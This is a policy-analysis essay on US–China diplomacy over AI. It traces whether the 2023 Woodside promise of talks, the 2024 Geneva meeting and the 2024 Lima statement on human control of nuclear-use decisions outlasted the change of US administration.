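# Do US–China understandings on AI survive a change of US administration?

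## What did the United States and China agree on AI in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached two understandings on artificial intelligence (AI). At Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first such talks between the two countries. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the two presidents agreed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An understanding here means something that two leaders say they agree on, recorded in published statements but not in a legally binding text.

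Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting, while Xi remained in power. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, report that Donald Trump, Biden's successor, revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy. In practice, that meant American leadership in the technology with few regulatory limits. Neither understanding legally bound Trump, so their survival depended on whether his administration saw any use in them.

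Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, handled much of the negotiation with Beijing. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) gives the American case for discussing AI with a rival that also wants to lead in it. He warns that terrorist groups could use AI to make new biological weapons or paralyse infrastructure, and that armed forces that let AI speed up their decisions could stumble into a war. But the Biden administration also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing wanted those restrictions lifted. The dispute over technology controls came up at Woodside, in Geneva and in Lima, and it explains much of how the AI talks went.

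### Woodside: a promise to talk

The Woodside summit, which Chinese documents call the San Francisco meeting, ended without a joint statement (Good Morning America, 2023). Each government instead published its own summary, or readout, and the two overlap only slightly on AI.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI, reporting that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) reports that the presidents agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation between the two countries in various areas", and lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" as the first example. It does not use the words "risk" or "safety" about AI.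 In his own remarks, Xi named AI, along with climate change, as an emerging field in which the two countries have common interests. He also complained that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

The two texts agree only that the governments would hold talks on AI. Neither gives a date, an agenda, the rank of the officials or the number of meetings. Washington wanted the talks to deal with dangers, while Beijing wanted cooperation on AI, to which the most obvious obstacle was American export policy. Each government could follow its own readout in Geneva and find that the other was discussing a different subject.

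### Geneva: one meeting, two subjects

The two governments described the agenda differently. The day before the meeting, the White House said in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) that the talks would cover how each government understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI systems. (The NSC is the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff.) The Chinese foreign ministry gave a wider agenda, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include chips.

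Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The American group also included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese group included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

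Afterwards the two governments again published separate accounts. A second White House statement under the same title (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive". It said the Americans stressed that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), described the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. It records Chinese support for a leading United Nations role in governing AI, and "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in the field. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's English site, has "repression" instead of "pressure".

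The American statement contains almost nothing that both sides affirmed in Geneva; even the line about keeping communication open refers only to the United States. In the Chinese text, both sides recognise that AI brings opportunities and risks, and both recommit themselves to the "important consensus" that the leaders had reached in San Francisco. Beijing calls such agreements between heads of state leader-level consensus and treats them as standing commitments. The American statement also describes the Woodside meeting slightly differently from the original readouts. In it, the leaders affirm the need to convene "government experts", but the word "experts" is in neither readout.

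Hardly anyone thought the meeting had achieved much. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that it produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied. A week after the talks, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, described the participants as mid-level officials and observed that both countries had set low expectations. Sullivan, who had every reason to present the meeting favorably, concedes that it brought no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed further work.

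Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the two countries agreed on so little because their delegations were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy people who hoped to get export controls lifted. The United States would not trade chips for safety commitments, so there was no deal to make. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly say that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

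Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disagrees about the American side. It says that generalist diplomats and NSC staff ran the Geneva channel, and that neither government had an institution with both technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over them. The lists of participants don't fully settle the matter. The Commerce Department housed the AI Safety Institute, the US government's model-testing body (since 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), but the White House did not say whether anyone from the institute attended. The Chinese team was not all diplomats either, since it included the science and industry ministries. The mismatch is clearest in who led each side and why they came. Two technology officials led the American team and brought a list of dangers, while the Chinese team's leader was a diplomat responsible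 for relations with the United States as a whole.

MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but the public record gives little support for this. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, neither summary mentions military AI, and the Asia Society points out that neither delegation was led by arms control officials.

The Biden administration wanted a second round of AI talks. At a press conference in Beijing in August 2024, Jake Sullivan listed "work towards another round" of these talks among the subjects of 14 hours of meetings (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The Lima readouts three months later give no date for another round, and the channel did not survive the change of administration.

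### Lima: the nuclear sentence

The Lima understanding began as an American idea. According to RSIS, the US committed in 2022 to preserve human control over nuclear weapons, and a State Department official urged China in May 2024 to match that commitment. Sullivan had suggested something similar for the nuclear powers in general. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* quotes him on requiring "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, meaning that a person rather than a machine would have to make the decision.

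China was slow to agree. A Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes months of American pressure against longstanding Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, which had resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled. Sullivan's essay gives two reasons for the reluctance. Chinese officials are sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral deal with Washington would put visible distance between Beijing and Moscow. The essay says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, while an interview a month later, Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), puts it at "nearly a year". Either way, the negotiations took up most of the time between the two summits.

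Why China eventually agreed is not known. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had refused, only weeks or months before, to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese, but said that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and that "we had this agreement today."

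The American text is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints it beside the Chinese foreign ministry's English version.

| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety | The leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and "improve AI safety" | No such clause |
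| Cooperation and benefits | Improve "international cooperation" and "promote AI for the good of all" | "enhance international cooperation and promote AI for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | Affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Stressed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No such clause |

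In both texts, the countries also welcome their co-sponsorship of each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. Otherwise, as at Woodside, only the American text mentions risk and safety. But the closest match on AI in the readouts is in the nuclear row, where thirteen words are identical, as one would expect of a phrase that negotiators had settled in advance.

Neither English version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, but its place next to the sentences on AI implies the link. The Chinese text from Xinhua, the state news agency, connects them more closely, because the nuclear clause ends a long sentence that begins with the two sides' dialogue on AI governance. An English report from Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the link explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

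The sentence is also narrower and softer than later descriptions of it. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning systems and intelligence analysis on which a leader would base that decision. The presidents affirmed a need, which is not quite the same as making a promise. In the 2026 interview, Sullivan said the two countries had agreed, as a matter of policy, never to hand the decision to an AI. Camp and Bachman describe an agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons systems, which is broader still. Both are fair readings of what the presidents meant, but they go further than the readouts.

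Sullivan acknowledged that the agreement was modest. He told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. His concern was that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach a "meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". That was why they chose an easy proposition: "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". NPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) paraphrased this as an important first step. Sullivan hoped that nuclear risk reduction would follow, by which he meant practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. But he did not predict a second step, and he answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the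 AI agreement.

### What kind of commitment this was

The United States can make a commitment to another country in three forms. A treaty, in US law, is a binding agreement that two thirds of the Senate has approved. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the president makes it without that vote, with or without authority from Congress. A non-binding instrument, such as a joint statement, creates political expectations but no legal duty.

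Woodside and Lima are both of the last kind, and are among its looser examples. Neither produced a signed document or anything to send to the Senate. The readouts contain no duties, duration or terms for withdrawal, and their verbs are "affirmed" and "stressed". Lima produced two separate summaries with one phrase in common, though Sullivan spoke there of an "agreement" and later wrote of a "joint statement". *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise argues that nuclear governments generally have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

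MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that each country decided to keep humans in control for its own reasons, regardless of the other's decision, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. That would make Lima close to a parallel unilateral commitment, in which each country declares its own policy alongside a similar one by the other. The year of bargaining still suggests that the announcement was a concession by Beijing. But if Sullivan is right about Russia, the concession was speaking jointly with Washington, and Beijing may have given up nothing by adopting the policy itself. A policy that a government holds for its own reasons should be easier for the next president to keep than a concession.

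### Four tests of durability

Durability here means that an understanding outlives the leaders who made it. It has four separate tests, which can give different results.

| Test | The promise of talks (Woodside) | The nuclear promise (Lima) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Does a later leader tell the other country again that the two governments should discuss AI risk? | Does a later leader repeat to the other country that humans must control the decision? |
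| Policy content | Does each government still hold that the dangers of AI are a subject for the two of them? | Does each government still hold, as its own policy, that a human must decide? |
| Channel | Do officials still meet? | Lima created no channel. Do the two sides discuss AI and nuclear risk anywhere? |
| Conduct | When they meet, do they work on the risks? | Do the armed forces run their nuclear systems so that a human does decide? |

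An understanding passes the first test, reaffirmation, if a later leader publicly repeats a predecessor's commitment to the other country. This test is the easiest to check, because the statement is public, but perhaps the least informative. A president can ignore a predecessor's words while domestic law keeps the policy in force, as US law on nuclear decisions may do. A president can also revive a channel under a new name and use it for different business.

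Conduct is the hardest to judge, at least for the nuclear promise, because both countries keep the workings of their nuclear command secret. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each side would have kept humans in control anyway, good conduct after January 2025 would be consistent with the Lima understanding but would not be evidence that it had any effect. The effect of the promise to hold talks is easier to assess, because neither government can hold a bilateral meeting alone. The two governments had held one such meeting by the time Biden left office.

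## What happened to the AI talks after January 2025?

The talks lapsed, though neither government appears to have announced that the channel had closed. American and Chinese officials held no second round for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers went so long without an official conversation on the subject. The understanding reached at Woodside had set no schedule and no terms for withdrawal, so either government could let the talks lapse by not proposing dates.

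Part of the gap belongs to Biden, who left office eight months after Geneva without a second round.

### AI dominance on paper

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the order that made AI dominance US policy. He told three senior aides, including the national security adviser, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. He told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and gave his staff 180 days to write an action plan.

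Trump's order doesn't mention China or international rules. It also didn't affect the promise of talks, because Biden had signed the AI order under review two weeks before he met Xi at Woodside. But the national security adviser, whose staff had helped lead the Geneva delegation, now had to remove Biden's AI policies.

Vice President JD Vance presented the policy publicly at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. His main target was Europe. He warned that too much regulation could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He was less direct about China. The American Bazaar quotes him accusing unnamed "authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for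 military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promising that the United States would block them. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, interpreted the speech as putting innovation ahead of both regulation and international accords.

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not. The declaration called for AI that is, among other things, "safe, secure, and trustworthy", the same three words the American delegation had pressed on the Chinese in Geneva nine months earlier. China gave up very little by signing, so its signature is weak evidence that Beijing's views had changed. The American refusal is better evidence of a change in Washington, because the United States declined to endorse language it had itself promoted.

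The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its online introduction to the plan says America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a section of the plan headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complains that the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies have produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce Departments to argue for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

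Most of the plan's international chapter is about selling American AI to allies and keeping it from adversaries. It recommends exploring location checks on advanced chips, adding export controls on components of chip-making machines, and getting allies to adopt matching restrictions. The chapter does not propose talks with China.

In the same chapter, however, the White House warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon bring new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the risks in American models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will have. It wants CAISI to test American models and to look for back doors and other weaknesses in adversaries' systems. Biden officials could have given the same warning, but they would probably also have treated these risks as a reason to talk to Beijing.

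China published its own plan that month. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes the plan's thirteen points, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai, as mainly about international governance, standards and norms. The Asia Society notes that Beijing prefers to handle these matters through the United Nations and bodies that China leads, including a World AI Cooperation Organization that Xi promoted at a Pacific summit in November 2025. So neither government was putting much effort into a bilateral channel.

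### The advice Sullivan gave

In an interview for the May 2026 Los Angeles Times story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan recalled telling the incoming team during the transition that they "should really pick up that dialogue" on AI. He said their view was "far more laissez-faire" and they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

This is one man's recollection, sixteen months later, of a private conversation about a channel he had helped build. But it fits what he said publicly at the time. Three days before leaving office, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Trump, like Biden, should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. A global framework is broader and vaguer than a second Geneva meeting, but someone who wanted such a framework is unlikely to have advised dropping the meeting.

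Julian Gewirtz, formerly the NSC's senior director for China, gives a similar but blunter account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He recalls Vance and other senior officials mocking AI safety, and concludes that a dialogue had no chance because "the United States didn't even want it". Sullivan and Gewirtz both worked for Biden, so neither is a neutral witness to what Trump's officials thought.

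Just Security's *Trump’s Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy*, written during the transition, judged that Trump and Xi were unlikely to prioritize an agreement on the most advanced AI, because the incoming team was hawkish and the Geneva talks had achieved little. It still considered a surprise possible, because Trump liked deals and had said on 18 December that the two countries could together "solve all of the world's problems".

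### Busan

Trump and Xi did not meet until 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, so for nine months there was no summit at which they could revive the talks. At least the Chinese side raised AI in Busan. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to cooperate on several problems, including money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) gave much the same list.

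There is no sign that Trump took up that suggestion. Mo and Zhang (2025), in *Xi, Trump chart course for Sino-US ties*, quote the ministry as saying that the two presidents agreed on cooperation in "economic, trade, energy and other fields". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the meeting as a trade deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and the treatment of American chip companies. In May 2026, two US officials said Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi in Beijing, which Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* called "a first".

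Xi's list could generously be read as a Chinese reaffirmation of Woodside, although a loose one, since Beijing had wanted cooperation on AI from the talks all along. Busan is better evidence of American indifference than of hostility, because Trump could have revived or rejected the talks there and seems to have done neither.

### Why nobody kept the talks going

The obvious explanation for what happened to the talks is the new administration's outlook, which includes two beliefs that should be considered separately. One is that AI is a race that one country will win, and the other is that AI safety is mostly a pretext for regulation.

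Competition with China can't explain much by itself, because the Biden administration was competing too. Axios reported that Biden officials privately described every move as calculated to keep China from winning. They were still adding chip restrictions in their last days in office, yet they had held talks. The larger change was in how officials saw safety, although the action plan clearly treated some of the dangers as real, just not as something to discuss with China. In terms of the four tests, the policy content of Woodside was no longer part of the American position by July 2025 at the latest.

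The best evidence for this explanation is how the lapse ended. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, and within weeks the White House was exploring new talks. Trump was still president and the Geneva talks' record was no better, but his officials now thought AI was more dangerous. Both Sullivan and Gewirtz describe the reversal in roughly those terms.

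The reluctance extended beyond Trump's circle. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Semafor quotes Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, as "very wary" of such a channel because he expected it to involve theft of intellectual property. A Democratic successor to Biden might well have continued the talks, but would have had to defend them against some of the same doubts.

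The Asia Society instead argues that the Geneva channel, along with the State Department envoy's post, failed to survive the transition primarily because generalists ran it, rather than technical institutions with real authority. Each new US administration replaces much of the bureaucracy's leadership, so a channel that depends mainly on a few White House and State Department officials ends when they leave. The Chinese foreign ministry, which had led the other delegation, had not gone through a change of government.

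The lack of institutions explains well why the talks lapsed so quietly. No agency had a standing duty to hold the next meeting, so none had to ask permission to stop. It explains less well why the talks stopped at all. If Sullivan's recollection is right, the new team knew about the channel and chose not to use it. The talks also resumed in 2026 even though, by the Asia Society's own analysis, both governments still lacked these institutions.

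CAISI offers a rough test of the argument, because it is the kind of technical body the Asia Society has in mind. It survived the transition under a new name, but that did not help the talks. The Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. Technical bodies are also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier job at Anthropic. A permanent office might have kept files, contacts and a draft agenda ready for a president who wanted them, but it could hardly have kept meeting the Chinese if the president was not interested.

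The Geneva talks also produced no results to protect, so no company, agency or ally lost anything concrete when the second round did not take place. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and lost them abruptly, and that the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic. Singer, who favours new talks, accepts that scepticism about the official dialogue was appropriate and notes that some former US officials shared it.

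Biden's own officials knew best how badly Geneva had gone, but they kept asking for another round. Sullivan could also point to Lima as evidence that slow talks with Beijing had eventually produced something. He described it to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal." Geneva's poor results meant that little would be lost by neglecting the channel, but they didn't oblige anyone to neglect it, and they didn't stop Trump from agreeing to new talks in 2026.

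The talks probably stopped because of the administration's outlook. They had no permanent office and little to show for themselves, so the administration could drop them without effort or consequence. It is hard to say from a single case how much each of these factors mattered, but a channel with a permanent office and a few successes might have survived sixteen months under an uninterested White House.

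### The talks that did continue

Experts who did not speak for their governments kept meeting, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. The best known on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements on dangers that AI developers should never risk. It had met near Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xiao reported in September 2026 that this series and "a growing number of Track II Dialogues" were already discussing many of the technical questions that would come up in an official channel. Singer convenes some of these meetings. The Asia Society regards Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, as the most active go-between.

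The Chinese participants also had more to talk about than in 2024. Around the time of the Paris summit at which Vance dismissed hand-wringing, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes several bodies that test models. In July 2025 one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework with Concordia for managing the risks of the most advanced systems. That September a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that cover loss of control over AI and its misuse for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that people involved had said such risks were on the agenda, but that they did not yet know what they thought about them. Chinese institutions were becoming more interested in the subject the Americans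 had brought to Geneva just as Washington stopped raising it.

The unofficial meetings could not replace the official ones, because no participant could commit a government to anything. Xiao writes that chances for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly have also become "increasingly limited", and asks for venues in third countries or online where they could talk without fearing for their future travel or academic exchanges.

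## Did the Lima promise on nuclear weapons survive?

The Lima understanding did not depend on meetings, so it could not lapse the way the talks did. The policy behind it has survived in Washington, mainly because the United States had adopted it two years before Biden and Xi met in Lima. The understanding with China has held up less well. No Trump official appears to have repeated the Lima sentence to China, and the two governments have never agreed on what it requires them to do.

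### The American rule

A nuclear launch takes several steps. Sensors pick up what may be an attack, analysts interpret the data, and officers brief the president. If the president decides to launch, people and machines transmit the order and fire the weapons. Official American texts call the steps before the decision "informing" it and the steps after it "executing" it.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who ordered a strike because of a false warning from an AI system would still have kept to it. In October 2025 RSIS warned that such a system could mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack, and that officers in a crisis might defer to it because its advice looked precise and neutral.

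American policy was already broader than that. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, records two commitments from 2022. In August, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, that they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Two months later, the Biden administration made a similar commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for the critical actions that inform or execute a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

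In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying framework turned the rule into a prohibition on agencies using AI to remove the human from those steps.

Congress adopted a narrower version in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise, among other things, "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of" presidential decisions on nuclear use. That principle covers carrying out the decisions, not the information used to make them. The advocacy group Encode, which welcomed the measure in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. "Should not" is also fairly soft wording. An earlier bill by Senator Edward Markey and others would have barred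 federal spending on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

Still, section 1638 is harder to undo than the other American texts, because only Congress can repeal a statute. Trump could have dropped the posture review's rule, the memorandum and the Lima sentence by himself. Section 1638 codifies only part of the policy, but Congress did not make it conditional on anything China does.

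For most of 2025 it was unclear whether Trump would keep the wider rule. He had decided to skip a Nuclear Posture Review, which, according to RSIS, every administration since 1994 had used to explain its position on nuclear use. The answer came on 31 October 2025, the day after Trump met Xi in Busan, when a French diplomat addressed a UN committee on behalf of France, Britain and the United States. In France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), the three countries restated their "long-standing commitment" to human control of the actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use.

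The Trump administration made the promise in its own name in its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. According to the Arms Control Association, the report commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and for executing them. Biden's review also said "in all cases", but the Trump version leaves out "all actions critical to". The omission could widen the rule beyond critical actions, or it could weaken the rule, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. Perhaps the administration only meant to shorten a familiar sentence. Either way, it has promised more than Biden and Xi did in Lima, and the policy content has clearly survived on the American side.

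### China's version

China had been much more guarded. Experts cited in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* said Beijing had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons systems should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements. In September 2024 China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not sign the final declaration. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that in Lima, two months later, China said for the first time that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

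The two texts asked for different things, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the Seoul declaration called for human control and involvement in "all actions" of a certain kind concerning nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's fuller quotation shows that these were actions that inform and execute decisions, which is the American formula. China therefore declined the broad promise in Seoul and accepted the narrow one in Lima. It may have had other objections to the Seoul declaration, which dealt with military AI in general. But the sequence suggests that Beijing was willing to say who makes the decision but not to say anything about its warning systems or launch procedures.

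China made its next statement in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. In the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes, the Chinese government says that people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and keep control of all "relevant weapons systems" to prevent unauthorised action.

The passage goes further than the Lima sentence in one respect, because it covers weapons systems and not just a single decision. But it is vaguer, since it does not name nuclear weapons or explain which systems are "relevant". Responsibility is also not the same as control, because a commander can be responsible for something a machine did without the commander's approval. The passage is closer to what Beijing had been saying at the United Nations before Lima than to the Lima sentence.

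The quoted passage of the white paper is consistent with the Lima promise and doesn't suggest that China has changed its position. But it is weak evidence that the promise would survive a change of leader, because Xi made the promise himself and was still in power when the white paper was published.

| Text | Deciding | Informing | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Assumes that the president decides | Human in the loop for all critical actions | Human in the loop for all critical actions |
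| Lima readouts, November 2024 | Human control | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Assumes that the president decides | Not covered by the principle of human action | "Positive human actions" |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Unclear | "Relevant weapons systems" under human control |
| US national report, 2026 | Assumes that the president decides | Human in the loop | Human in the loop |

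### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. These systems warn of an attack, support the leader's decision and transmit the order. Mexico led the drafting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed country voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

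In the preamble to its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024, quotes the words on human control, and urges other countries to make similar declarations. The resolution goes further than the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed countries to publish policies that put this into practice and, where national security allows, to tell other governments how they do so.

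The American vote was therefore not a rejection of the Lima promise. In their joint explanation, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and restated their own commitment in the next sentence. The vote is also not good evidence of a change under Trump. The Assembly had never voted on this subject before, so there is no vote under Biden to compare it with, and Britain and France voted the same way without a comparable change of government.

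A better explanation is that nuclear-armed countries don't want others to tell them how to run their command systems. RSIS argues that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, and that these governments wanted to guard against that. Russia called the discussion premature until the nuclear powers had talked among themselves. According to RSIS, China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers.

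There is still some tension in the American position. By promising to keep humans involved in informing and executing a decision, the United States has already accepted much of what the Assembly demanded. Its no vote kept that principle in place but avoided endorsing a request to explain how the government applies it.

The change of administration is visible in the US vote on the companion resolution, which covered military AI in general. It asked for little beyond informal discussions in Geneva, and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), but this time it voted no, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Britain and France did not vote against the resolution, and China neither opposed it nor abstained.

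The United States' *Explanation of vote after the vote* said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American forces. That fear is out of proportion to a few days of discussion, but it fits the policy of AI dominance. The statement also welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which would include an understanding between two presidents like the one in Lima. The objection to the UN therefore left Trump free to take up the subject with Xi.

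### Has anyone repeated it to China?

President Trump does not seem to have reaffirmed the Lima promise in his first sixteen months back in office. At the United Nations in the autumn of 2025, American diplomats were considering a draft resolution that quoted Lima, but they restated the pledge the United States shares with Britain and France instead. This was not necessarily a snub, since they were speaking jointly with those two countries, which had no part in Lima. Three days later, an American delegate spoke about China at length, accusing Beijing of the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War and of refusing meaningful arms control. The remarks on China do not mention AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

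The 2026 national report comes closer to a reaffirmation. China belongs to the NPT, and a United States statement to the review conference mentions a side event that American officials held to discuss the report. Chinese diplomats could easily have learned what it contained. But the administration was telling all the treaty's members about an American rule, not repeating to China what an American president had agreed with Xi.

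Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published just before the two presidents met in Beijing that May, recommended that they "reaffirm this commitment" to human control made in Lima, and perhaps go further. Chatham House evidently did not think they had already reaffirmed it. After the meeting, Trump said he had discussed a nuclear arms pact with Xi, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying U.S.-China ties* (2026). Such a pact would be far more ambitious than the Lima promise, but discussing one does not renew that promise.

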